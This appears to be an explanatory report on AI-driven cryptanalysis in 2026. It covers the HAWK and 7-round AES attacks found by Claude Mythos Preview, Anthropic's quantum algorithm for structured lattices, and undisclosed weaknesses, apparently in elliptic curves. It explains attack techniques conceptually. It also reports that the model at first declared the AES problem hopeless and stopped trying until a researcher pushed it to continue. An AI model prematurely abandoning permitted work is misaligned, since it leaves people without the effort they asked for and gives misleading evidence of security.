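| HAWK-512 | 452 → 257 | 2^132 → 2^75 | 2^150 → 2^108 |
| HAWK-1024 | 940 → 513 | 2^274 → 2^150 | 2^288 → 2^182 |

HAWK-256 is a deliberately weak version that HAWK's designers provided for attackers to target. The 67-million-fold improvement that Anthropic announced assumes the earlier attack took 2^64 steps, but the paper's own figure of 2^62 gives an improvement of about 17-million-fold. The new attack is practical in either case. Straznickas and Weis recovered signing keys for two HAWK-256 public keys made with the official software, and HAWK's own checking program accepted signatures made with them.

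The table also shows what Anthropic means by halving the effective key size. Breaking HAWK-1024 now requires blocks of 513 dimensions, close to the 452 that HAWK-512 used to require. A user who wants the old strength of HAWK-512 therefore needs a key about twice as long.

Anthropic describes the larger versions as still impractical to attack. A machine doing 10^18 operations a second would take about ten million years to do 2^108 operations. But 2^108 is the figure that Straznickas and Weis can prove, and it allows for nearly four million searches. Their less rigorous estimate for HAWK-512, which uses the methods of HAWK's designers, is about 2^81 operations. The same machine would finish those in less than a month. Neither figure includes moving data in and out of memory, and nobody has attempted the attack at that size. Still, few people would choose a new standard with such a thin security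 margin.

The attack is specific to HAWK. It does not work against Falcon, a related signature scheme that NIST is standardising. Anthropic says it does not affect lattice-based cryptography in general, which includes ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

### HAWK's withdrawal and the earlier failure of SIKE

Anthropic sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June, weeks after the scheme had reached the third round. They reviewed the paper and asked for better credit to earlier work. Anthropic posted the result to NIST's public mailing list on 28 July, and the designers withdrew HAWK the next day, according to the timeline in *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen, 2026). NIST confirms the withdrawal on its *Round 3 Additional Signatures* page, last updated on 13 October. Qtonic Quantum (2026) counted about 17 hours between the public post and the withdrawal, but the designers had known about the attack for at least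 four weeks.

Doubling the size of HAWK's keys would have restored its security, but it would also have removed most of HAWK's advantage in size and speed over its rivals, which was the main reason to choose it.

SIKE's failure in 2022 was much worse. NIST had moved it into the fourth round of its main post-quantum competition only a month earlier, according to *Post-quantum encryption contender is taken out by single-core PC and 1 hour*. The attack worked on a version meant for real use, and larger keys would not have stopped it. To let two people agree on a key, SIKE published some extra information about each person's secret, and the attack used the theorem from 1997 to recover the secret from that information.

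HAWK also failed because of the number system that helps keep its keys small. The sign flip comes from that system, and Straznickas and Weis show that some other number systems have no such flip. A scheme can therefore be weaker than the general problem that inspired it, and breaking one scheme doesn't necessarily break related ones. For example, SQIsign, a signature scheme from the same branch of mathematics as SIKE, is still in the third round.

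### Removing one guess from an attack on AES

AES-128 scrambles a 16-byte block in ten rounds. In each round it replaces every byte using a fixed table called the S-box, moves the bytes around, mixes them in groups of four (except in the last round) and adds part of the key. Cryptographers often attack versions with fewer rounds to gauge the full cipher's safety margin. In 2013 Patrick Derbez, Pierre-Alain Fouque and Jérémy Jean published an attack on seven rounds that takes as much work as 2^99 AES encryptions. It needs 2^105 chosen plaintexts, messages the attacker picks and gets the victim to encrypt with the same secret key. Nobody had found a faster attack using that amount of data.

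The attack uses a technique called meet-in-the-middle. In the simplest example, a cipher has two halves, each with its own 20-bit key. Trying every pair of keys would take 2^40 attempts. The attacker can instead encrypt a known message with each possible first key, store the roughly one million results, then decrypt the ciphertext with each possible second key and look for a match. That takes only about 2^21 steps, but the attacker has to store a large table.

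For AES, the table describes the middle four rounds. When 256 messages that differ in one byte pass through these rounds, taking one byte of each result gives a list of 256 bytes. There are 2^2048 possible lists of that length, but the structure of AES allows only a tiny fraction of them. After some refinements, the attacker needs to tabulate about 2^88 possibilities, which doesn't require knowing the key. The attacker then guesses the key bytes needed to undo the outer rounds, works out the list from the real ciphertexts, and looks it up in the table. A wrong guess will almost never produce a match.

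Each unknown byte multiplies the number of guesses by up to 256. In 2010 Orr Dunkelman, Nathan Keller and Adi Shamir noticed that one of the unknown bytes only changed the order of the list. Instead of the list, they stored how often each value appeared in it. Because these counts don't depend on the order, they could compute them without guessing that byte.

Mythos Preview found a fingerprint that also ignores a second byte. Nasr and Carlini explain in *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box* that this byte had looked harder to avoid because it passes through the S-box. The S-box, however, takes the reciprocal of a byte, in an arithmetic with only 256 numbers, and then applies a fixed and fairly simple transformation. The model used this structure to show that, once the attacker takes reciprocals, the unknown byte changes every value in the collection in the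 same way, multiplying it by one unknown number and adding another.

An example with ordinary numbers shows why this helps. Multiplying 2, 5 and 11 by 3 and adding 4 gives 10, 19 and 37. The gaps change from 3 and 6 to 9 and 18, so the second gap is still twice the first. Someone who knew neither the 3 nor the 4 could match the two sets by comparing the ratios of their gaps. The AES version also has to work when the values are in an unknown order, and the model found two ways to do that. The model named the idea a Möbius Bridge, after the type of function that links the two sides.

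Removing the guess cuts the number of passes through the attack's main loop from 2^96 to 2^88, a factor of 256. The net gain also depends on how long each pass takes. In the 2013 attack, each pass takes 1,280 table lookups. The obvious way to compute the new fingerprint takes about 2^19 lookups, which would make the whole attack slightly slower than the old one. The model then found a shortcut that reduced a pass to about 1,690 lookups, for a net gain of 256 × 1,280/1,690, or about 194. Further shortcuts reduced it to 388, fewer than in the 2013 attack, for a gain of about 840. Anthropic's "200-800×" covers this range.

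Nasr and Carlini also timed the main parts of both attacks on a real computer, and the gain was smaller. The new attack was about 360 times faster than the 2013 attack as published, and about 115 times faster than a version of that attack with the new shortcuts added.

The attack is still impractical because it needs 2^105 chosen plaintexts. Just transmitting them at a terabyte a second would take roughly 20 trillion years, according to *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026). Cryptographers often judge an attack by the largest of its data, time and memory requirements, which for this attack is still 2^105. A variant that balances the three reduces the largest from 2^99 to 2^96.3, an improvement of only about 6.5 times.

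The full cipher also has three more rounds. The new trick is hard to extend to them because it works on a byte that has only one S-box between it and the middle of the cipher. Every other unknown byte passes through the mixing step, which destroys the pattern. The best attacks on all ten rounds are only about four times faster than trying every key.

### Sixty hours, a billion tokens and some encouragement

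The researcher who ran the HAWK project had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices. Several copies of Mythos Preview worked together, with access to published papers and mathematical software. The researcher mostly gave them project-management advice, such as how to keep track of ideas. The copies nearly missed the key idea because one of them rejected it as infeasible. Another kept working on it and found a way to use it, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed that the attack worked. Finding, developing and testing the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 at the prices Anthropic charges customers.

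The AES attack cost about the same, but the researcher had to push the model to try. Its early runs ended with messages that there was "nothing easy to find" in the most-studied cipher of its kind. The researcher replied that models tend to think the problem is impossible and so don't try. The model then rewrote its own search instructions to ask for genuinely new ideas.

The researcher sent the model three more substantive messages over the next three days. He or she first told it to stop looking for simple attacks, then refused to let it switch to a different cipher, and finally offered some encouragement. None contained any mathematics. The model found the Möbius Bridge three days after the last message and spent a few more days refining the attack. By the end it had produced a billion tokens, the words and parts of words that language models write.

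Nasr and Carlini say the model made these discoveries "completely autonomously". *An improved attack on 7-round AES* describes the model as a tool, since people chose the problem, built the system and guided the search. Both descriptions fit the record. The model supplied the mathematics, but work on AES would have stopped early if a person had accepted its initial negative answer. The need for a person to push back offers little protection against attackers, who can do the same.

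The early runs also show that an AI's failure to find an attack may be only weak evidence that a cipher is strong. The model reported that the problem was hopeless, but it later made progress with different instructions.

The model made more progress on ciphers that people have studied less. LEA, an internationally standardised cipher for small devices, has 24 rounds. The best published attack on 13 of those rounds needed 2^98 pairs of plaintexts and 2^86 work. The model's attack needs fewer than 2^30 encrypted plaintexts, about a billion, and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. The model also found a practical attack on 6 of the 32 rounds of Serpent, where published attacks had needed more than 2^70 pairs and 2^90 decryptions. Its gains on Salsa20, Poseidon and SHA-1 were less than tenfold.

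The LEA and Serpent results turned attacks that nobody could run into ones that finish on ordinary hardware, which is a bigger practical change than the AES result. They do not threaten the full versions of either cipher. When Anthropic announced the results, it had not yet published the details and was still working out which LEA keys are harder to recover. If the results hold up, they support the company's view that many less familiar ciphers have had too little scrutiny.

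### How new the ideas were

In *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) treats the HAWK attack as a meaningful result and the AES attack as a small increment. His main concern about HAWK is that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics, only well-known tools that nobody had combined. Asked for its opinion, Claude told Green that this was "a little embarrassing for the field".

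Saarinen, a cryptographer at Tampere University, agrees that the HAWK team already knew most of the ingredients. Two of them came from HAWK's designers, as described above. Straznickas and Weis thank the team for help with attribution and say that working with AI makes it harder to give proper credit. The new parts seem to be the choice of the sign flip, the lattice built from it, and the proof that Ducas's algorithm still works there.

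Human researchers were also getting close to the HAWK attack. At the Eurocrypt conference earlier in the year, Cong Ling, a cryptographer at Imperial College London, and co-authors had proposed a related way of halving the dimension. Ling wrote to NIST's mailing list on 30 July that the group had been "outpaced by AI", and called this a historic moment at which AI had beaten humans at cryptanalysis. Human cryptographers might well have found the attack within a year or two, but perhaps only after NIST had made HAWK a standard.

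So the lack of new mathematics is not very reassuring, because combining published ideas may be enough for an attack. Green thinks the newer kinds of public-key cryptography offer AI "a lot of fertile ground", but also that this is a very good time for the ability to arrive, because the world is still choosing its post-quantum algorithms and can easily drop a weak one.

Saarinen's own work suggests that such results do not depend on Anthropic's researchers. Using AI, Saarinen extended a recent attack on the McEliece family of schemes and solved five prize challenges that had been open since 2023–24. Three of them took less than seven minutes each on a laptop. The competition had closed, so Saarinen did not receive the $50,000 in prize money. The attack works only for unusual parameters.

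### Who checks an attack that nobody can run

Anyone with a large server can check the HAWK attack by running it, but nobody will ever run the AES attack. Nasr and Carlini, who are not cryptography experts, spent several hundred hours over nearly a month learning enough to check the model's claims and write the paper.

Since they couldn't test the whole attack, they tested its parts:

- They ran a complete version on a miniature AES with a 24-bit key, and it recovered all eight keys they tried.
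- They ran it on real seven-round AES with two shortcuts. The program built only the one table entry it would need, and used the key to locate the right messages. It recovered 50 keys out of 50.
- They tried all 2^32 guesses for four of the key bytes, and only the correct guess matched the table.
- They proved in Lean that wrong guesses rarely match the full fingerprint. The attack uses a shortened one, and the proof assumes that wrong guesses behave like random data, so the case for the attack still rests on the experiments.

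Several researchers who developed the 2010 and 2013 attacks also commented on a draft. Their comments and the other checks are good evidence that the attack would work as described. But the checking took far more effort than the discovery. Nasr and Carlini estimate that the core idea took tens of hours to find. Anthropic expects academic cryptography to have more findings than people can check, as software maintainers already do.

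AI can also do some of the checking. In June, a month before Anthropic's announcement, *Cryptanalysis of HAWK* (Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues, 2026) described what looked like a far more serious attack on HAWK, which would run in polynomial time if four assumptions held. Saarinen implemented the attack with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in about two days, using a few hundred prompts. At a toy size of n = 8, the step under test succeeded in 17 of 2,467 attempts. At n = 16, it failed in all 51 attempts, and a key number-theoretic quantity had grown far faster than the paper allowed, so one of the assumptions was wrong. Saarinen published this result ten days after the original paper, and Ling, one of its authors, accepted the correction.

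That check worked because part of the attack could run at a small size. For attacks where no part can, Nasr and Carlini want cryptographers to write their techniques in a form that a computer can verify. They estimate that such a system would have let them finish the AES paper about ten times faster. Saarinen expects conferences to start requiring machine-checkable proofs when a proof is a paper's main contribution. Some conference papers already run to 80 pages, including 50 pages of proofs that reviewers don't have to read.

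## The lattice papers and the post-quantum standards

HAWK was only a candidate standard when Claude Mythos Preview found its weakness. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic released four papers on the lattice mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which are already standards. One paper gives a quantum algorithm that would, in theory, break very large versions of these schemes far faster than anyone had expected. At the key sizes in use, the algorithm is much slower than older attacks, which are already far too slow to be practical. The other three papers made a different kind of lattice look safer.

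ML-KEM is already widely used. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) lists Chrome, Safari, Signal and iMessage among the products that support it.

### Learning with errors

ML-KEM and ML-DSA both rely on a problem called learning with errors. In a small version, the secret is two numbers, x = 5 and y = 8, and all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after dividing by 31. The owner of the secret publishes equations in x and y but changes each answer slightly.

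| Equation | Exact answer | Published answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3x + 7y | 9 | 10 |
| 10x + 4y | 20 | 19 |
| 6x + 11y | 25 | 26 |

School algebra recovers 5 and 8 from the first two exact answers, but it gives x = 0 and y = 28 from the first two published answers. Solving the equations involves multiplying them by various numbers, which also multiplies the errors.

With two unknowns, an attacker can test all 961 possible pairs against enough equations and keep the one that nearly fits them all. ML-KEM-512, the smallest version of ML-KEM, has 512 unknowns and uses remainders after division by 3,329. No known algorithm, classical or quantum, solves the general problem in polynomial time under the conditions cryptographers use, according to *TAPAS* (2025), a paper that supplies data for AI research on the problem. Finding the unknowns is a lattice problem because the possible exact answers form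 a grid. The published answers lie close to one grid point, which the attacker has to find.

The noisy equations can serve as a public key. To send one bit, someone adds a few of them together, then adds 15 (about half of 31) to the answer if the bit is 1. For example, adding the equations for 3x + 7y and 6x + 11y gives 9x + 18y, with a published answer of 5. To send a 1, the sender changes the answer to 20. The owner knows x and y, so they can work out that 9x + 18y is really 3 and subtract it from 20 to get 17. This is close to 15, so the bit is 1. For a 0, the result would have been 2. An eavesdropper who doesn't know x and y can't do the subtraction.

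### The pattern in ML-KEM and ML-DSA

In the plain version of the problem, every coefficient is random. A square block of equations in 512 unknowns therefore has 262,144 unrelated coefficients. The structured version generates most of them from a few. With four unknowns, the coefficients might look like this:

| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| −7 | 2 | 9 | 5 |
| −5 | −7 | 2 | 9 |
| −9 | −5 | −7 | 2 |

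Each row after the first is the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last number moved to the front and its sign changed. The four numbers in the top row therefore determine all sixteen. In ML-KEM and ML-DSA, each such block has n = 256 rows. ML-KEM-512 arranges its blocks 2 by 2, so its rank, k, is 2, and 1,024 numbers determine all 262,144 in the full matrix.

The pattern makes keys smaller and the arithmetic faster. ML-KEM-512's public key is 800 bytes, while the smallest public key in FrodoKEM, a scheme that uses unstructured lattices, is 9,616 bytes. The difference adds up when a browser sets up many connections to load a single page.

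Designers knew that the pattern might also help attackers, but accepted it largely because it hadn't done so in practice. According to the official security analysis of Kyber, as ML-KEM was called before standardisation, the best known attacks "do not make use of the structure in the lattice". The cr.yp.to blog (2026) quoted this passage in June while criticising the case for ML-KEM. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected when NIST chose the schemes in 2022. In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) recalls asking people "why dance on the ledge?" when larger keys would avoid the risk, and never getting an answer that fully made sense.

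### A faster attack on much larger keys

Anthropic's main paper, whose long title begins *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, shows that the pattern does help a quantum attacker if n is large enough. The clearest account of what this means for real keys comes from the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a newly formed panel of 21 cryptographers, several of whom had received the results on 16 November. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time, leaving out less important factors, as

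n^(poly(k) · log n)

where poly(k) stands for some polynomial in the rank. If k stays fixed, the exponent grows only as fast as log n. Theorists call this quasi-polynomial. It grows faster than any fixed power of n, but much more slowly than an exponential.

With invented numbers, suppose the older attack takes 2^(n/2) operations and the new one takes n^(20 log n), with logarithms to base 2.

| n | Older attack | New attack |
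|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^128 | 2^1,280 |
| 4,096 | 2^2,048 | 2^2,880 |
| 65,536 | 2^32,768 | 2^5,120 |

The new attack overtakes the old one near n = 6,400, where each takes about 2^3,200 operations and nobody could run either.

CIRG estimates that the attack would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against ML-KEM-512 or ML-DSA-44, the smallest versions of the two standards, even on assumptions that favour the attacker. By comparison, NIST intended ML-KEM-512 to be about as hard to break as AES-128, for which an attacker has to try up to 2^128 keys. Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) describes the attack's running time as longer than the life of the galaxy. A machine doing 10^18 operations a second would take more than 10^275 years to do 2^1000 of them.

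The larger versions of ML-KEM also don't suit the attack, because they keep n at 256 and raise k to 3 or 4, while the theoretical speed-up appears only as n increases. After reading the paper, Aaronson added a note that the cost is exponential in a polynomial of the rank, and that the effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether someone can improve this (reproduced in Tsai, 2026, *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*).

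Unlike the other two schemes, Falcon, whose official name will be FN-DSA, has a larger version that increases n, from 512 to 1,024, which is the direction that favours the attack. Both values are still tiny compared with what the attack needs. Ryan thinks cryptographers should reassess the strength of all three schemes, but that nobody using them needs to act yet.

### Less confidence in one kind of lattice, more in another

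Before November, people could defend structured lattices by saying that the best attacks ignored the structure. The new algorithm gets its speed from the structure, so they now have to argue that exploiting it doesn't help at the sizes people use. That claim is narrower and has less of a track record behind it. Anthropic said the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*), but it still calls ML-KEM and ML-DSA two of "the strongest public key algorithms available" (Otto, 2026, *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*).

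The doubt is about the long term because published attacks tend to improve. CIRG considers it reasonable to expect a better version of this one in the near future, but leaves open whether improvements will make real keys any easier to break. In the invented example, reducing the 20 to 2 would lower the work at n = 256 to 2^128, the same as the older attack. That tenfold reduction would be much larger than the one Mythos Preview achieved on HAWK, which roughly halved an exponent, but no theorem rules it out.

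Structured lattices also face a separate line of attack that needs no quantum computer. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) derives one such attack from theorems in other recent preprints. The paper names ChatGPT as its author, "with a lot of prompting" from Smart. The attack takes slightly less than exponential time in some cases, but the paper gives no key size at which it would beat older attacks, because the sizes involved are astronomical. CIRG says Anthropic's result is separate from classical attacks of this general kind, which build on OpenAI's refutation of a well-known conjecture about the difficulty of logic puzzles.

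Unstructured lattices looked more secure after November. Anthropic told reviewers that it had found no faster quantum attack on them, and no faster classical attack on mainstream lattice schemes, structured or unstructured. The other papers also strengthened the theory behind unstructured lattices, though CIRG does not detail how.

That theory connects the random problems used in cryptography to harder-looking ones. In 2005 Oded Regev proved that anyone who could solve random cases of learning with errors could also use a quantum computer to solve the hardest cases of some older lattice problems. When the keys are large enough for the proof to apply, a scheme built on the plain version therefore can't fail just because its designers chose an easy family of random equations. Similar proofs exist for the structured version, but they depend on the hardness of problems on structured lattices,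 the family that the new algorithm attacks. If those problems turn out to be easier than people thought, the proofs offer less reassurance.

Aaronson expects cryptographers to fall back on unstructured lattices and accept the larger keys. CIRG more cautiously recommends that organisations keep moving to the current standards, because a quantum computer could break the older public-key systems with far fewer resources than this attack needs. It also recommends the highest security level each application can support. For ML-KEM, this means a larger k, which also increases the resources the new attack needs. CIRG urges NIST to prioritise standards based on more varied mathematics, even if they are less efficient. NIST has already picked one non-lattice backup, HQC.

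### Whether the announcement was overblown

Rumours circulated for days before the papers appeared. Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency executive who had heard about the result in advance, posted a hash of the main paper's title as proof that he knew it. Michael DeBono then used two AI models to guess plausible titles until one matched the hash. By that weekend, some people feared that an AI company had broken the encryption used across the internet.

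The result was less serious than those fears suggested. Inquisitr's *Anthropic says Claude models found theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption* (2026) quotes Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a computer scientist at MIT, as saying that the attack would matter only in a world with quantum computers "larger than the Earth or more". According to the same article, the machine would need many more atoms than the observable universe contains, which would make it far larger than the Earth.

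Matishak and Martin describe a backlash among security experts, who pointed out that useful quantum computers are still years away and that the result does not affect RSA. Both points are true, but they are weak objections to the papers because cryptographers designed ML-KEM for a world in which large quantum computers exist and RSA has already failed. A better objection is that the attack would be impractical even in that world. The computer scientist Richard DeMillo makes this case in Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), which complains that news coverage described the work as cracking advanced encryption. Anthropic had not claimed this, and said on the day that the results had no practical consequences for today's security systems.

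Several cryptographers were nonetheless impressed. One who reviewed the findings told NPR that they were a surprise "as a theoretical matter". According to Constantin (2026), in *Kobeissi says Anthropic’s cryptography result is ‘very significant’*, Nadim Kobeissi, who had obtained a copy early, called the result "very significant" and thought it had come entirely from prompting Claude. Aaronson called it a huge development in cryptanalysis that posed no imminent danger.

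One of Aaronson's reasons for calm, that systems do not usually rely on these lattice methods alone, is weaker than it looks. The lattice method is usually paired with an elliptic-curve method, and an attacker has to break both. This protects well against a classical attack on lattices, but a quantum computer large enough to run the new algorithm could easily break the elliptic-curve method, so security would depend on ML-KEM alone. Pairing ML-KEM with another method that resists quantum computers, such as HQC, would help more.

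### Yilei Chen's claim in 2024

Cryptographers had faced a similar alarm in April 2024, when *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* (Chen, 2024) announced a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for learning with errors. The algorithm required errors that were small enough relative to the modulus, and ML-KEM's were too large. But the method applied to both structured and unstructured lattices, and *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis* (2024) noted the following month that most of NIST's proposed standards used lattice problems.

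Eight days after Chen posted the paper, Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently found a bug in the ninth step of the algorithm. Chen did not know how to fix it and withdrew the main claim.

Chen's result would have been much stronger than Anthropic's. Chen claimed polynomial time instead of quasi-polynomial, and the result would have left unstructured lattices with no obvious advantage. The November result is narrower, but it comes with proofs computer-checked in Lean, which matters a lot because announced breaks in this field often fail. For example, a paper in May 2026 claimed to break ML-KEM, Falcon, HAWK and NTRU. Daniel Apon, a former NIST cryptographer, found that its attack on ML-KEM targeted a quantity that is the same for every secret key, so it could not reveal the key, according to *A New Paper Claims to Break ML-KEM, Falcon, Hawk, and NTRU*.

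Checking the proof in Lean would probably have exposed Chen's bug before anyone else read the paper, because the faulty step would have failed the check. But a formal proof may not match every claim in the paper it accompanies, as Number 10 cautions, and a proof about running time for large n does not by itself show how much computation the attack needs at n = 256. To estimate that, CIRG had to optimise the attack, and it used AI models to help with both tasks.

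### What a failed search is worth

Anthropic also tried and failed to turn the algorithm into a practical threat to deployed systems, and it found nothing against unstructured lattices. Should these failures make people more confident?

A failed search for serious flaws in unstructured lattices should increase confidence in them, by an amount that depends on how likely the search was to find such a flaw if one existed. Suppose someone initially believes there is a 5% chance that a serious flaw exists. If the search had a 50% chance of finding it, the failure should lower that estimate to about 2.6%. If the search had only a 10% chance, the estimate should fall only slightly, to about 4.5%.

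The new algorithm is a reason to put that chance higher. The same effort found a deep and unexpected result on closely related problems, so the models were evidently able to make progress in this area. Their failure to find an attack on unstructured lattices is therefore stronger evidence than the same failure by a system that had never found anything. CIRG calls the findings "meaningful evidence" for the security of mainstream unstructured schemes.

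The case of ML-KEM is less reassuring because the search did find something, and the hope is that nobody can develop it much further. Several outside cryptographers have had the results since 16 November, but most researchers first saw them on 30 November, so few people have had long to try. Anthropic (2026) gave some further reassurance on 5 December, saying in a joint statement with OpenAI that separate, undisclosed weaknesses the two companies had found in other cryptography were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

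Outsiders can't yet reliably quantify any of this. In early runs on AES, Mythos Preview stopped trying until a researcher pushed it to continue. If a search for attacks on lattice schemes ended that early without finding any, it would be very weak evidence that the schemes are secure, and much weaker than if many agents with varied instructions had searched for months. CIRG has asked AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems they failed to break and how much effort they spent on each.

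## The undisclosed weaknesses reported in December 2026

On 2 December 2026, two days after Anthropic published its lattice papers, the US government announced that AI companies had discovered weaknesses in cryptography already in use. As of 5 December, nobody has published what the weaknesses are, which algorithms have them or what resources an attack would require. The US and British governments and two AI companies say that the discoveries are real. Almost all of the more specific claims come from people interpreting official documents or repeating what someone told them. Most of these people suggest that the weaknesses are in elliptic-curve cryptography.

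### What governments and companies have confirmed

Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the rumours before the lattice papers included false claims that someone had broken RSA. When the papers appeared, they seemed to explain the rumours.

On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and also sets the rules for protecting classified US systems, told the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said that "frontier SI companies" had told the government about new findings that affect some of the cryptography in use today. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI.) It called these findings, alongside quantum computing, a "significant threat". The press release names no company or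 algorithm, and leaves open whether an attacker would need a quantum computer. Most of the later speculation starts from a list of algorithms in a longer advisory released with it.

In a calmer joint statement the same day, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Office of the National Cyber Director confirmed the disclosures. After consulting the companies, they judged that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography concerned. That wording does not rule out an attack that threatens a few valuable targets now, or many people later. The agencies connected the discoveries with AI's recent success on unsolved mathematical problems, but again named no algorithm.

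Late that night eight companies published a statement supporting the guidance. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, lists them as Apple, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Cloudflare, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. In the statement, which appears in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to breaking news from tech companies*, the companies urge organisations to adopt NIST's post-quantum standards as soon as possible and offer help. They don't mention any discovery.

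At first, all this seemed to concern the lattice papers. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) presented the advisory as following from them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had also responded on 2 December, but only by urging organisations to follow its existing timetable.

The next day Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists that the discovery was new, valid and separate, and that it concerned other algorithms "currently in use" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The NCSC had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers, but he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. That would be equally consistent with an attack that only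 a state has the resources to carry out and with one that needs a quantum computer more powerful than any yet built.

NIST, which sets US civilian cryptography standards, posted a short statement late on 3 December. The agency said it had assessed the research that Anthropic reported and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It told organisations to speed up their migration and promised an earlier timetable for retiring the older methods. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that the research NIST assessed appears to be the published lattice work, so the statement doesn't seem to address the private disclosures.

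On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that the government had been referring to weaknesses their researchers had separately found while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses "are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed", so patching one program will not remove them. The companies do not consider them an immediate threat to the public. However, they are bringing forward the migration of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, which suggests that they think a practical attack could come fairly soon. They did not say which algorithms are affected, when they found the weaknesses, or whether both companies found the same one.

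They also did not say whether an attack would need a quantum computer. Eamonn Postlethwaite, a cryptographer at King's College London, had told the Science Media Centre on 3 December that three kinds of discovery would fit the official statements: a faster attack using ordinary computers, a faster attack using quantum computers, or better quantum error correction, which would make a code-breaking quantum computer easier to build. Nothing public at that point favoured any of them. The 5 December statement makes better error correction unlikely, because that would be progress in building computers, not a weakness in the mathematics of encryption. Either kind of faster attack is still possible.

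### How an elliptic curve protects a key

The speculation is easier to follow with some background on why people trusted elliptic curves. In a small example, the curve is the set of points (x, y) that satisfy y² = x³ + 2x + 2, where all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after dividing by 17. A fixed rule "adds" any two points to give another point on the curve. Adding the point G = (5, 1) to itself gives 2G = (6, 3). Adding G again and again then gives (10, 6), (3, 1) and (9, 16), with no obvious pattern. The curve has 18 such points, plus one extra element that acts as zero.

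The private key is the number of copies of G to add together, say 13, and the public key is the resulting point, (16, 4). The owner can compute the public key quickly by doubling G to reach 2G, 4G and 8G, then adding 8G, 4G and G. With a 256-bit private key, this method takes a few hundred additions.

An attacker who knows only G and (16, 4) has to find the 13. This is the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem. Trying 1, 2, 3 and so on would work here, but there is a faster way:

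1. List the first five multiples of G, which end with 5G = (9, 16).
2. Subtract 5G from the public key. The result is (13, 7), which is not on the list.
3. Subtract 5G again. The result is (10, 6), which the list shows as 3G.
4. Add up the steps: 5 + 5 + 3 = 13.

On a curve with N points, the list and the subtractions each take about √N steps. A 256-bit curve has about 2^256 points, so the attack takes about 2^128 steps, which is why cryptographers say such a curve has 128 bits of security. A list with 2^128 entries would not fit on any computer. John Pollard published a version in 1978 that needs very little memory but takes about as many steps.

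Victor Shoup proved in 1997 that no method that only adds and compares points can do much better. A much faster attack would therefore have to use a special property of the curve or its coordinates. Researchers have found such properties in a few unusual families of curves, which designers avoid. Nobody has published such an attack on well-chosen curves since Neal Koblitz and Victor Miller independently proposed this kind of cryptography in 1985.

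RSA and ordinary discrete logarithms do have such shortcuts, which rely on breaking whole numbers into small primes. Points on a curve don't break up this way, so an RSA key needs about 3,072 bits to match the security of a 256-bit curve.

Two 256-bit curves protect much of the internet: P-256, a NIST standard, and Curve25519, designed by the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein. Software agrees on keys with X25519, which uses Curve25519, and signs with Ed25519, which uses a closely related curve. NIST also has a larger curve, P-384, with 192 bits of security against the same attack.

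### Why people suspect 256-bit curves

Everything in this part is inference or hearsay. Much of it originates in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026). Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the cryptography libraries of the programming language Go, published this interpretation within hours of the advisory. In the advisory, the NSA tells operators to inventory their cryptography and treats some algorithms differently from others.

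| Instruction in the NSA advisory | Algorithms |
|---|---|
| Check for these in particular | Elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521; EdDSA signatures; pairing-based cryptography; DSA signatures; old versions of Diffie–Hellman key exchange |
| Use at least this for roots of trust, the keys that vouch for all others | RSA with 3,072-bit keys, or P-384 |
| Accept where older systems need it | RSA with 2,048-bit keys |

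Valsorda notices that P-256 is in the first row because it isn't one of the two exceptions. EdDSA usually means Ed25519, and pairing-based cryptography, which some newer signature schemes use, mostly relies on groups of about 256 bits. DSA and the old versions of Diffie–Hellman have almost disappeared from the web. RSA is not in the first row. Valsorda concludes that 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought", while RSA and P-384 might serve as a stopgap.

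Valsorda also thinks the attack runs on ordinary computers. The NSA called the discoveries a significant threat without mentioning any progress towards a large quantum computer, and a new quantum algorithm would not be much of a threat without one.

The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi replied the same day that the NSA had dropped P-256 from its approved algorithms a decade earlier. Its absence now is therefore weak evidence of a new break, according to a summary in int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026). The advisory's wording supports this objection, because it describes the algorithms in the first row as examples of those missing from the NSA's two approved lists, the older of which dates from 2015. An official who didn't know about the discoveries could therefore have written much the same row.

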